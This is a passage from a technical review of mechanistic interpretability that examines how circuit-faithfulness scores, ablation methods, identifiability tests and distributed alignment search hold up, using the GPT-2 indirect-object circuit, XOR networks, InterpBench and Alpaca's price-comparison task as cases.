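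Every head's minimality score was at least 1% of the model's logit difference. This is a weak requirement, especially as the team could choose a favourable set $K$ of other heads to remove first when testing each head. For example, after the team had removed all the name movers and negative heads, removing backup head 11.9 changed the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the change. With the other two name movers gone, removing name mover 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which still counted in favour of keeping it.

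### How the measurement changes the score

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied how they tested it. The original test ablated whole heads, but the hypothesis specifies which heads pass information to which others, and at which tokens. The team instead ablated every connection outside the circuit at the specified tokens. The typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. They found this worrying because the new test followed the hypothesis more closely than the original did.

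The score fell when the team used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, although for connections the difference could have been due to chance. It also fell when they ablated at every token rather than only where the hypothesis allows it. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is taken. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The second method also gave much higher scores on the real prompts.

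The spread in this example is realistic. Miller and colleagues found large differences between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so part of the 87% comes from errors that offset each other, as in the examples Scheurer and colleagues built for causal scrubbing.

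These results undermine the 87% figure as a measure of how much of the mechanism the circuit contains. They weaken the claims about the heads' roles much less, because some of the evidence for those roles, such as the copying experiment on the name movers' weights, doesn't involve ablation.

One practical response is to report several measures together. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that combines thirteen methods for finding circuits with six kinds of diagnostic. They justify the range of diagnostics by noting that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Reporting several diagnostics makes it harder to pick a flattering number, but diagnostics that share prompts and replacement values are not independent evidence.

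### Statistical tests on six circuits

A percentage also needs a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Preserved behaviour.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to have the higher score. The team allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
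- **Localisation.** Once the circuit is disabled, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's. If the two still rise and fall together, information about the task remains outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant connection matters, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

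The tests covered two circuits that researchers had built by hand into small transformers and four discovered in trained models. The discovered circuits were the indirect object circuit, one for induction, one for completing descriptions of Python functions (docstrings) and one for choosing a later year in phrases like "from 1973 to 19".

| Circuit | Preserved behaviour | Localisation | Minimality |
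|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstrings | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The hand-built circuits show that a circuit can pass all three tests. The two circuits from GPT-2 small did worst, while the induction and docstring circuits come from very small models.

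Failing the test of preserved behaviour is weak evidence against a circuit that nobody claimed was exact, because the test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that was 1% weaker than the model on every prompt would fail, while one that was far too strong on half the prompts and far too weak on the rest would pass. Failing the localisation test is more informative. That result agrees with the high incompleteness scores, which a different team obtained using different methods, so there is good reason to think that something outside the circuit also contributes to the task.

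The result on minimality and the earlier finding that every head matters can both hold, because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues tested heads and could remove others first, whereas Shi and colleagues tested single connections with the rest of the circuit in place. A connection to a backup head can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

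The same study offers the best evidence that the indirect object circuit is not a chance finding. The circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even ones 90% as large as the whole model. Disabling it also did more damage than disabling a random circuit of the same size.

The damage comparison has a flaw, however. When the team replaced activations with values from altered prompts, disabling the entire model did less damage than disabling only the circuit. This can happen because replacing every activation gives the model's normal output for the altered prompt, while replacing only some creates a mixture that no prompt would produce. The anomaly disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from disabling a circuit is not a sufficient measure of its quality. They also note that their first two tests pass a circuit when they find no significant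 difference, and that they did not check how often a poor circuit would pass.

### Prompts that separate the rules

The algorithm attributed to the circuit selects the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues define the task as selecting the name that is not the subject of the last clause. These two rules give the same answer on the original prompts. To tell them apart, the team mentioned the indirect object a second time by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. Both names then occur twice, so the first rule can't select either, while the second still selects "Mary".

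GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7%, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. This confirms that repetition affects the model's choice. But the model still ranked the right name higher in about three quarters of the prompts, even though the algorithm as stated gives no basis for choosing between the names.

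*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) extends this design with a prompt that names Mary three times and John twice. If the circuit suppresses the name that occurs most often, it should output "John". This is a stricter test than the earlier prompt because the algorithm predicts a specific wrong answer rather than no clear preference between the names.

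Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on a wider set of variants.

| Variant | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object first | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | 98.8% |
| Subject first | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | 99.6% |
| Letters for names | The second prompt with "Person X" for John and "Person Y" for Mary | 99.8% |
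| Passive | When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by | 94.8% |
| Indirect object repeated | The first prompt with "Mary was talking on the phone" inserted before the last clause | 68.4% |
| Three people | Sam goes to the store too, and the last clause is "John and Mary gave a drink to" | 60.8% |

In the last two rows, the model departs from the algorithm in opposite ways. When the indirect object occurs twice, the algorithm gives no answer, but the model is right more than half the time. With three people, the algorithm finds "Sam", the only name that occurs once, but the model misses it in about four cases out of ten.

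The model could be highly accurate on the other variants by using different circuits, so Rai and colleagues used an automatic method to find a separate circuit for each variant. Each circuit consisted of the most important 5% of the model's connections. They then compared pairs of variants that differ in one respect, and counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling error could explain.

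| Model | Both circuits transferred | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions. One pair differs only in whether Mary or John comes first, which the original study treats as irrelevant. Miller and colleagues had already found that the 26-head circuit scores consistently higher when the subject comes first.

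These tests apply to the automatic circuits, which are different from the 26 heads. When transfer fails in only one direction, the two circuits may still share a core, because one may contain everything the other needs plus something extra. Only the pairs in which neither circuit transferred are good evidence of different mechanisms, and GPT-2 small has one such pair.

Rai and colleagues mixed indirect object prompts with an unrelated task, continuing a repeated sequence of names, and looked for a single circuit in GPT-2 small. Its faithfulness was 0.63 on both tasks. The circuit found on indirect object prompts alone also scored 0.63 on that task, but only 0.24 on sequences. The circuit found on sequences alone scored −0.47 on indirect objects. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit came from one or both of these separate circuits. So a good score on a dataset doesn't rule out two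 mechanisms that each handle part of it, or rival circuits that score equally well on the same prompts.

### The state of each link

Attention heads are adequate units for the part of the task they cover. Moving a name from one position to another requires them, and the experiments on them gave clear results. But the contribution of the MLP layers remains unexplained, even after these retests.

The claim about location is well supported for the 13 heads of the simpler circuit, because they have large effects and most of their roles are also visible outside the original prompts. The evidence for the other 13 heads is weaker, and some of the connections are superfluous. It is also fairly clear that the list of heads is incomplete.

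The roles assigned to individual heads have held up best, but partly because the retests mostly scored the whole circuit and hardly examined those roles. The label "name mover" may be too narrow. On repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers and their backups also raised the logit of the correct next token, so they seem to copy more than names. *Case Study*, an online assessment of the circuit against many validity criteria, notes that the original study did not check whether disabling these heads also harms unrelated tasks.

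The connection that carries the position of the first "John" to the name movers has the strongest support of any in the circuit, because the team predicted the source of the signal and then confirmed it with a separate intervention. How the induction heads produce that signal is unknown.

The three-step algorithm is accurate for the 15 templates but only a rough approximation beyond them. GPT-2 small does use repetition to choose a name, but when both names occur twice, it distinguishes the two people in some other way that the algorithm does not include.

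## Networks with a known mechanism: do the tests pick the right circuit?

Nobody knows the true mechanism in GPT-2 small, so when two circuits for the same behaviour score equally well, researchers can't check which one the model uses. They can check in two kinds of small network. One kind is so small that a computer can list every possible explanation, and the other contains an algorithm that researchers built in. With either kind, researchers can find out whether the usual tests single out one explanation, which is the question of identifiability.

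### Listing every explanation of an XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in the two orders common in the field.

In the order the team calls "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. The team ran every subgraph of the network with everything else deleted and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 or 0.5 when one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If every activation above 0.3 counts as a 1, the neuron computes "or". If only activations above 0.7 count, it computes "and". Either reading is valid as long as the later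 neurons can be read in a way that fits. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 536 each.

Researchers using the opposite order, "what-then-where", choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The team tested two algorithms for XOR. One checks whether "A or B" and "not both" are both true. The other checks whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true. For each set of neurons that might hold these intermediate results, the team swapped in values from other inputs, made the same swaps in the algorithm, and measured how often the two outputs agreed, a share called interchange intervention accuracy. The team found 159 ways of matching neurons to steps that scored 100%, including matches for both algorithms.

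Some of this abundance is less troubling than it looks. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a function with random outputs would get all four right one time in sixteen. The search for circuits also included subgraphs that contain one another. Explanations can also differ harmlessly in their level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, so interpretations can't be unique unless the level of detail is fixed. But Méloux and colleagues did fix it, since all their explanations consist of logic gates. Their two algorithms have different intermediate steps, and requiring a perfect score on a causal test did not rule out either one.

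Larger networks had many more explanations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had only one circuit with one reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, perhaps because this left the network less spare capacity. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

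### What breaks a tie

Testing on more inputs does not reliably distinguish candidate subcircuits. In an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons, trained on slightly noisy inputs, the two best subcircuits performed too similarly to tell apart, even on inputs far outside the usual range, such as 0 and 10. After training without noise, the best subcircuits did differ, but one performed better on noisy inputs and another on the out-of-range inputs.

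When circuits tie, choosing the smallest can be worse than not choosing between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network copies its input, X, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the network's output perfectly. The table shows the outputs when a researcher sets X to 1 and one node to 0.

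| | Full network | Only A | Only B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the larger circuit matches the network in every row. Intervening on single nodes identifies it, whereas preferring smaller circuits would have excluded it. The completeness test for the indirect object circuit uses the same logic.

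*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looks for such ties in pretrained language models from three families by testing every subset of small groups of neurons on questions in ordinary language. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Researchers can therefore reduce the ambiguity by studying prompts that the model answers confidently, although their explanation may then hold only for those prompts.

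### Building a network around an algorithm

Enumeration is impossible in larger networks, so some researchers build networks whose mechanism they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a short, readable program directly into the weights of a transformer. The program might compute what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Because nothing is learned, the mechanism is known exactly. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 such programs with their compiled transformers.

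Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained ordinary transformers to follow a given algorithm. An earlier method, interchange intervention training, assigns each step of the algorithm to a part of the network. During training, it swaps values in both the algorithm and the network, and penalises the network whenever their outputs differ.

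The method never intervenes on the parts that have no assigned step, so a network can pass even if those parts affect its output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 in one node, but one spare node also adds x and another subtracts it. These contributions cancel, so the network gives the right output and passes every swap at the assigned node. However, swapping the value of one spare node would change the output. Gupta and colleagues found this problem in practice, as some parts outside the intended circuit had large effects. They added a training penalty for any change in the output when they swapped a part that should be irrelevant. With this penalty, the parts inside and outside the circuit separated clearly.

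The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 transformers. The team used 16 of them to compare automatic search methods. ACDC, one of the best, goes through a network's connections and removes each one whose ablation changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all connections from gradients, which is much faster. It did poorly, but a refined version, EAP-IG, did well.

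The weights of InterpBench's networks are distributed much more like those of normally trained networks than compiled weights are. When the parts that ACDC rejected were ablated, the networks' accuracy also followed that of normally trained networks more closely than the accuracy of compiled networks did. But each network performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. More seriously, the training penalises any part outside the circuit that affects the output, and any part that compensates for a swapped value. The networks are therefore trained not to have parallel routes and backup heads, which are a main reason why circuits in language models are hard to identify. This probably makes InterpBench an easier test than a real model, so failure on it is a reason to doubt a method, but a method that succeeds may still fail elsewhere.

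### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness score in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using ten InterpBench networks and four published circuits from pretrained models. They made rival circuits by replacing some parts of a known circuit with the same number of parts from outside it, so that size could not explain any difference in score. The replacements ranged from one part to three quarters of the circuit.

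The team measured each circuit's faithfulness and held-out performance. Faithfulness was the similarity between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's on 100 prompts, with everything outside the circuit replaced by resampled, mean or zero values. Held-out performance was usually the share of the circuit's answers that matched the full model's on 100 new prompts, always with resampled values outside the circuit. The team counted a pair as misranked when the circuit with higher faithfulness had worse held-out performance. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits from pretrained models, with the average loss in held-out performance for those pairs in brackets.

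| Task | Resampled values | Mean values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8 points) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Later year | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstrings | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Faithfulness under zero ablation ranked the later-year circuits no better than chance. It did worse than chance in one InterpBench network, where an edited circuit with worse held-out performance scored higher than the planted mechanism in 72% of comparisons. The edited circuit's held-out performance was 61 points lower on average.

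Held-out performance always uses resampling, so the columns for mean and zero ablation partly reflect disagreement between ablation methods, which Miller and colleagues had already found. The first column is a fairer test of the score, which did reasonably well there.

Faithfulness with resampling did less well on the circuits that researchers would have to choose between in practice. When the team compared the outputs of four automatic search methods on the pretrained models, it misranked between 13% and 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Many of these mistakes were choices between nearly equal circuits. The average loss was only one or two points, and with 100 test prompts, one point is about one prompt. Across all the search results, misranking was about twice as common in the pretrained models as in InterpBench (18.0% against 8.7%), which fits the suspicion that planted mechanisms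 are an easier case.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the altered inputs that a circuit receives during the test. The circuit's parts still run, but many of the signals they normally get from the rest of the model have been replaced, and some circuits happen to be less affected by the replacements than others. To test this explanation, the team took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals. In 96 cases, a restoration corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. Often a small change was enough, such as restoring the excluded inputs of a single component. This supports the explanation, but the team tried up to 50 restorations per pair. We would also need to know how often the same procedure overturns a correct ranking to judge how strong the support is.

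Held-out performance does not identify the mechanism either. In all ten InterpBench networks, the circuits that EAP-IG found performed at least as well on average as the planted circuit of the same size. In one network, they matched the model's answers 100% of the time, while the planted circuit matched them 97.8% of the time. Some of these circuits may contain all the important connections of the planted one and differ only in unimportant ones. Even so, a researcher choosing by performance would often have had no reason to pick the planted circuit.

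### Different circuits for rare and common words

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit a search method finds for the same task, and proposes a method with stability guarantees. However, different circuits may not mean different mechanisms.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this with a copying task. The model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should predict the target. The team drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition, each time on new sequences, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

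The circuits differed a great deal, but word frequency explained little of the difference. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The circuits still performed similarly. In the four larger models, a circuit's accuracy was between 88% and 96% on its own band and one to three percentage points lower on the others.

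These averages hide an exception in the largest model, where circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% on common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the larger size of the circuits for rare words, which contain more connections. In a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models.

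The connections that the circuits share are the best evidence for a common mechanism. In all models but the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. They included most of the heads known to perform this kind of copying. Connections found in only one condition rarely reappeared in another run.

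The team also reports that adding a band's own connections to the core shared by all conditions helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helped that band. This figure is harder to interpret because the reported gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, yet the team says elsewhere that connections unique to one band add almost nothing. The test may therefore have measured everything outside the core.

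In another experiment, the team swapped internal states between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. This figure is for the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By then the model has largely computed its answer, so the result shows that the answer has the same format in every band but gives little evidence of how the model computed it.

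To check whether these tests would have detected two mechanisms, the team trained small transformers that either copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on the first token. The circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their combined connections, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect a large difference. However, the team used only models in which copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers, and a pretrained model's mechanisms may be much less neatly separated.

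When testing a circuit, many researchers keep all outgoing connections of every component in it, including those the search rejected. In the largest model, this raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit looked almost perfect.

### One mechanism or several?

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria do not determine a unique explanation, while Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits can be partial and noisy descriptions of one mechanism. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a circuit is a set of connections and a mechanism is what those connections compute. If a model has several routes for the same signal, a search that drops connections one at a time has to keep one of them, and which one it keeps can depend on small differences between prompts.

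However, search noise can't explain the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit. Their rival explanations also all give the right answers, and Bayat Makou and colleagues rely heavily on equal performance to argue that their own circuits compute the same thing. But networks can give the same answers using different algorithms, such as the Clock and the Pizza. Circuits that perform equally well may therefore share a mechanism, but equal performance can't establish that they do.

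For the copying task, a single mechanism is still the more plausible explanation, because the circuits share connections, including some that involve known copying heads. It is less clear whether the circuits differ only because the searches are noisy or also because the models contain several complete routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results do not settle this, and that researchers would have to ablate several circuits together, because a spare route can hide the effect of losing one.

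The finding may not carry over to other tasks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible analysis choices and obtains circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. The circuits that Rai and colleagues found for variants of the indirect object task also did not transfer reliably. A researcher who finds two different circuits therefore has to test each on the other's prompts, repeat the search to see which connections recur, and intervene on the parts that only one circuit contains.

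## Price comparison in Alpaca: matching an algorithm to a language model

Researchers can also search for an algorithm chosen in advance in networks far larger than the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, did this in a language model with seven billion parameters. (A different Wu led the study of group multiplication.)

### One task and four algorithms

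Alpaca is a version of LLaMA with extra training in following instructions. Each prompt told it to say yes if an item's price was between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. The prompt then gave a price, such as 3.50 dollars. The team chose bounds that differed by 2.50 to 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made errors outside this range. Within it, Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

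The team proposed four algorithms, which differ in what they compute before they answer:

1. Lower bound: one yes-or-no variable records whether the price is above the lower bound. The final step also checks the upper bound.
2. Both bounds: two yes-or-no variables record whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. The answer is "yes" if both are true.
3. Midpoint: one variable holds the midpoint between the bounds. The answer is "yes" if the price is no further from it than half the distance between the bounds.
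4. Interval: one variable holds both bounds, and the final step checks whether the price lies between them.

All four give the right answer to every prompt, so Alpaca's answers alone can't show which of them it uses, if any.

### Swapping one variable

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match its variables with parts of the network so that changing a variable and changing the matching part always have the same effect. They test this with interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it has on another input. Here is an example for the algorithm with both bounds.

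| | Price | Bounds | Above the lower bound | Below the upper bound | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 9.00 | 3.00 and 8.00 | true | false | no |
| Source prompt | 2.00 | 4.00 and 7.00 | false | true | no |
| Base prompt after the swap | 9.00 | 3.00 and 8.00 | true | true (from the source) | yes |

To make the same swap in Alpaca, the researchers use activation patching. They copy the activation that they think represents "below the upper bound" from the source run into the base run. If they are right, Alpaca should say "yes", although it says "no" to each prompt on its own. Copying an activation that represented only the final answer would produce a "no".

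The algorithm predicts the result of every such patch, and the share of correct predictions is the same interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) that Méloux and colleagues measured:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{network}_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = \text{algorithm}_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

Here $b$ is the base prompt, $s$ is the source prompt, $V \leftarrow s$ means the variable $V$ takes its value from the source, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Geiger and colleagues' general theory describes ordinary activation patching and causal scrubbing in the same terms.

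A useless match can score well above zero, because there are only two answers and many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Randomly chosen directions scored about 50% for the first two algorithms and 60% for the others.

### Learning which directions to swap

At each token and layer, Alpaca represents the text so far as 4,096 numbers. Information such as "above the lower bound" could be spread over all of them, so it may not match any single neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions in the space of these numbers rather than for single neurons.

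The method first multiplies the activation by a rotation matrix, $R$. This describes the same point with new axes, much as turning the grid on a map changes a town's coordinates without moving the town. It then replaces some of the new coordinates with those from the source prompt and rotates the result back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\left[(1-m)\circ R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\circ R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

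The list $m$ contains a 1 for every coordinate to replace and a 0 for every other, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry.

The researchers train $R$ on many pairs of prompts. After each batch of swaps, they adjust the axes slightly to make the algorithm's predicted answers more probable, without changing the model's weights. In the original method, they have to choose in advance how many coordinates each variable gets. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, also learns this number. In successful runs, a variable took up 5% to 10% of the coordinates, or roughly 200 to 400. Researchers still use the original method, for example in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

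The matrix for Alpaca has 16.8 million entries, and training adjusts them to increase the same agreement that later counts as evidence. A high score could therefore come from fitting the matrix rather than from Alpaca itself, so the controls are unusually important.

### Scores and controls

Wu and colleagues searched seven layers at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They ran each search three times and reported the best result.

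| Algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Both bounds | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | about 60% |
| Interval | 72% | about 60% |

The first two algorithms scored at least as high as Alpaca's own accuracy of 85%. That accuracy is only a rough limit on the score, because a swap can occasionally correct one of Alpaca's errors. The high scores were concentrated around layer 10 at a token shortly after the price, and in later layers at the last token. Alpaca therefore seems to make the comparisons soon after processing the price and to copy the results to the end of the prompt later.

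The two successful algorithms are compatible, since the first is a less detailed version of the second. The low score for the interval algorithm doesn't rule out an interval variable, because the team searched only from the price onwards and the bounds come earlier in the prompt. Alpaca could store the interval at those earlier tokens, and attention heads could still retrieve it from there after a swap. Wu and colleagues accept that failing to find a structure does not prove that it is missing.

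To check for overfitting, the team trained the search for the lower-bound algorithm on prompts with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49. The resulting directions scored 94% on those bounds and 95% on the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. The algorithm with both bounds still scored 83% when the team put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False". On prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the score was 71%, so Alpaca probably makes the same comparisons on those prompts but fails at a later step.

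The team also searched a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task. The best score was 69%, barely above the 66% for always giving the more frequent answer. The search could even find directions that made this model output "dog" and "give", but the directions from the random model scored 0% on all the generalisation tests. This is good evidence that the Alpaca result isn't simply overfitting, although the team searched only the first layer of the random model, and the best match in Alpaca was around layer 10.

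### A pathway that is normally dormant

A direction can also generalise well without being the one the network uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how, using an activation of two numbers, drawn as a point in a plane. The horizontal coordinate is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect later layers. The vertical coordinate is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0 in normal runs.

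Suppose the activation is (−1, 0) on the base prompt and (1, 0) on the source prompt. Swapping the horizontal coordinate has no effect on the output, and swapping the vertical one replaces 0 with 0. But a search can also choose the diagonal direction, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two points differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along this diagonal, so the swap gives

$$(-1,\,0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (-1,\,0) + (1,\,1) = (0,\,1).$$

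The vertical coordinate is now 1, a value it never has in a normal run, and the output changes. The difference between the prompts came from the horizontal coordinate, and the effect on the output came from the vertical one. The swap has created a pathway that the network does not normally use.

Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which send this information, and the name movers. It contributes little to the task, but they found a direction there too.

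| What the team swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when the team removed the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on the disconnected part. (Every direction there affects some later component, so the team treated the directions that the name movers do not use as disconnected.)

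MLP layers have plenty of room for such directions. This layer computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. The team found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. The team therefore expects similar directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components.

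The directions in the table also worked with new names, objects and sentence templates, so generalisation tests like those on Alpaca can't rule out this error. The directions generalise because the disconnected coordinate does track the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a token has to pass through, and testing each direction's role with further experiments. Wu and colleagues searched Alpaca's residual stream, so this objection is less serious for their result.

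### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that such directions simply reflect how networks represent information, and that the proposed test would also reject genuine directions.

Wu and colleagues use a small network from the original study as their example. For an input $x$, its hidden activations are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second activation plus the third, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues regard the third activation as the genuine carrier and the direction $(1,1,0)$ as an illusion. If the input is 1 and the source is 5, a swap along either direction changes the output to 5. Wu and colleagues point out that even the genuine direction, $(0,0,1)$, has a disconnected part.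 Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap along this vector changes the output to only 1.8.

This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction using a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length gives 5 again, so the genuine direction passes, but so does the supposed illusion. Both directions leave a remainder along $(0,2,1)$ because the small network has only one output, so we can't use this network to tell whether the test works.

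The reply is still right that, in general, a genuine direction can contain a disconnected part, because activations naturally vary in ways that have no effect later in the model. If a direction loses most of its effect when researchers remove that part, that is evidence against it.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. When they repeated the search, they reached about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They add that the logit difference can be misleading, because lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often share a signal, so three components that each reduced the difference by half would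 together reverse the answer.

The original study also reports stronger effects in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, where a swap could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The reply's argument is stronger here because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the search only had to find a way of producing one particular answer.

Both teams reject the claim that the MLP carries the order of the names. In this example, the low IIA alone would have been enough reason to doubt the claim. But the team could find such directions even in an MLP with random weights, so it makes sense to test for a disconnected part when IIA is high too.

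### Any algorithm in any network

DAS uses rotations, so it can find a variable only if the variable lies along straight directions. Causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation can be any reversible function, however complicated. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

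1. The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

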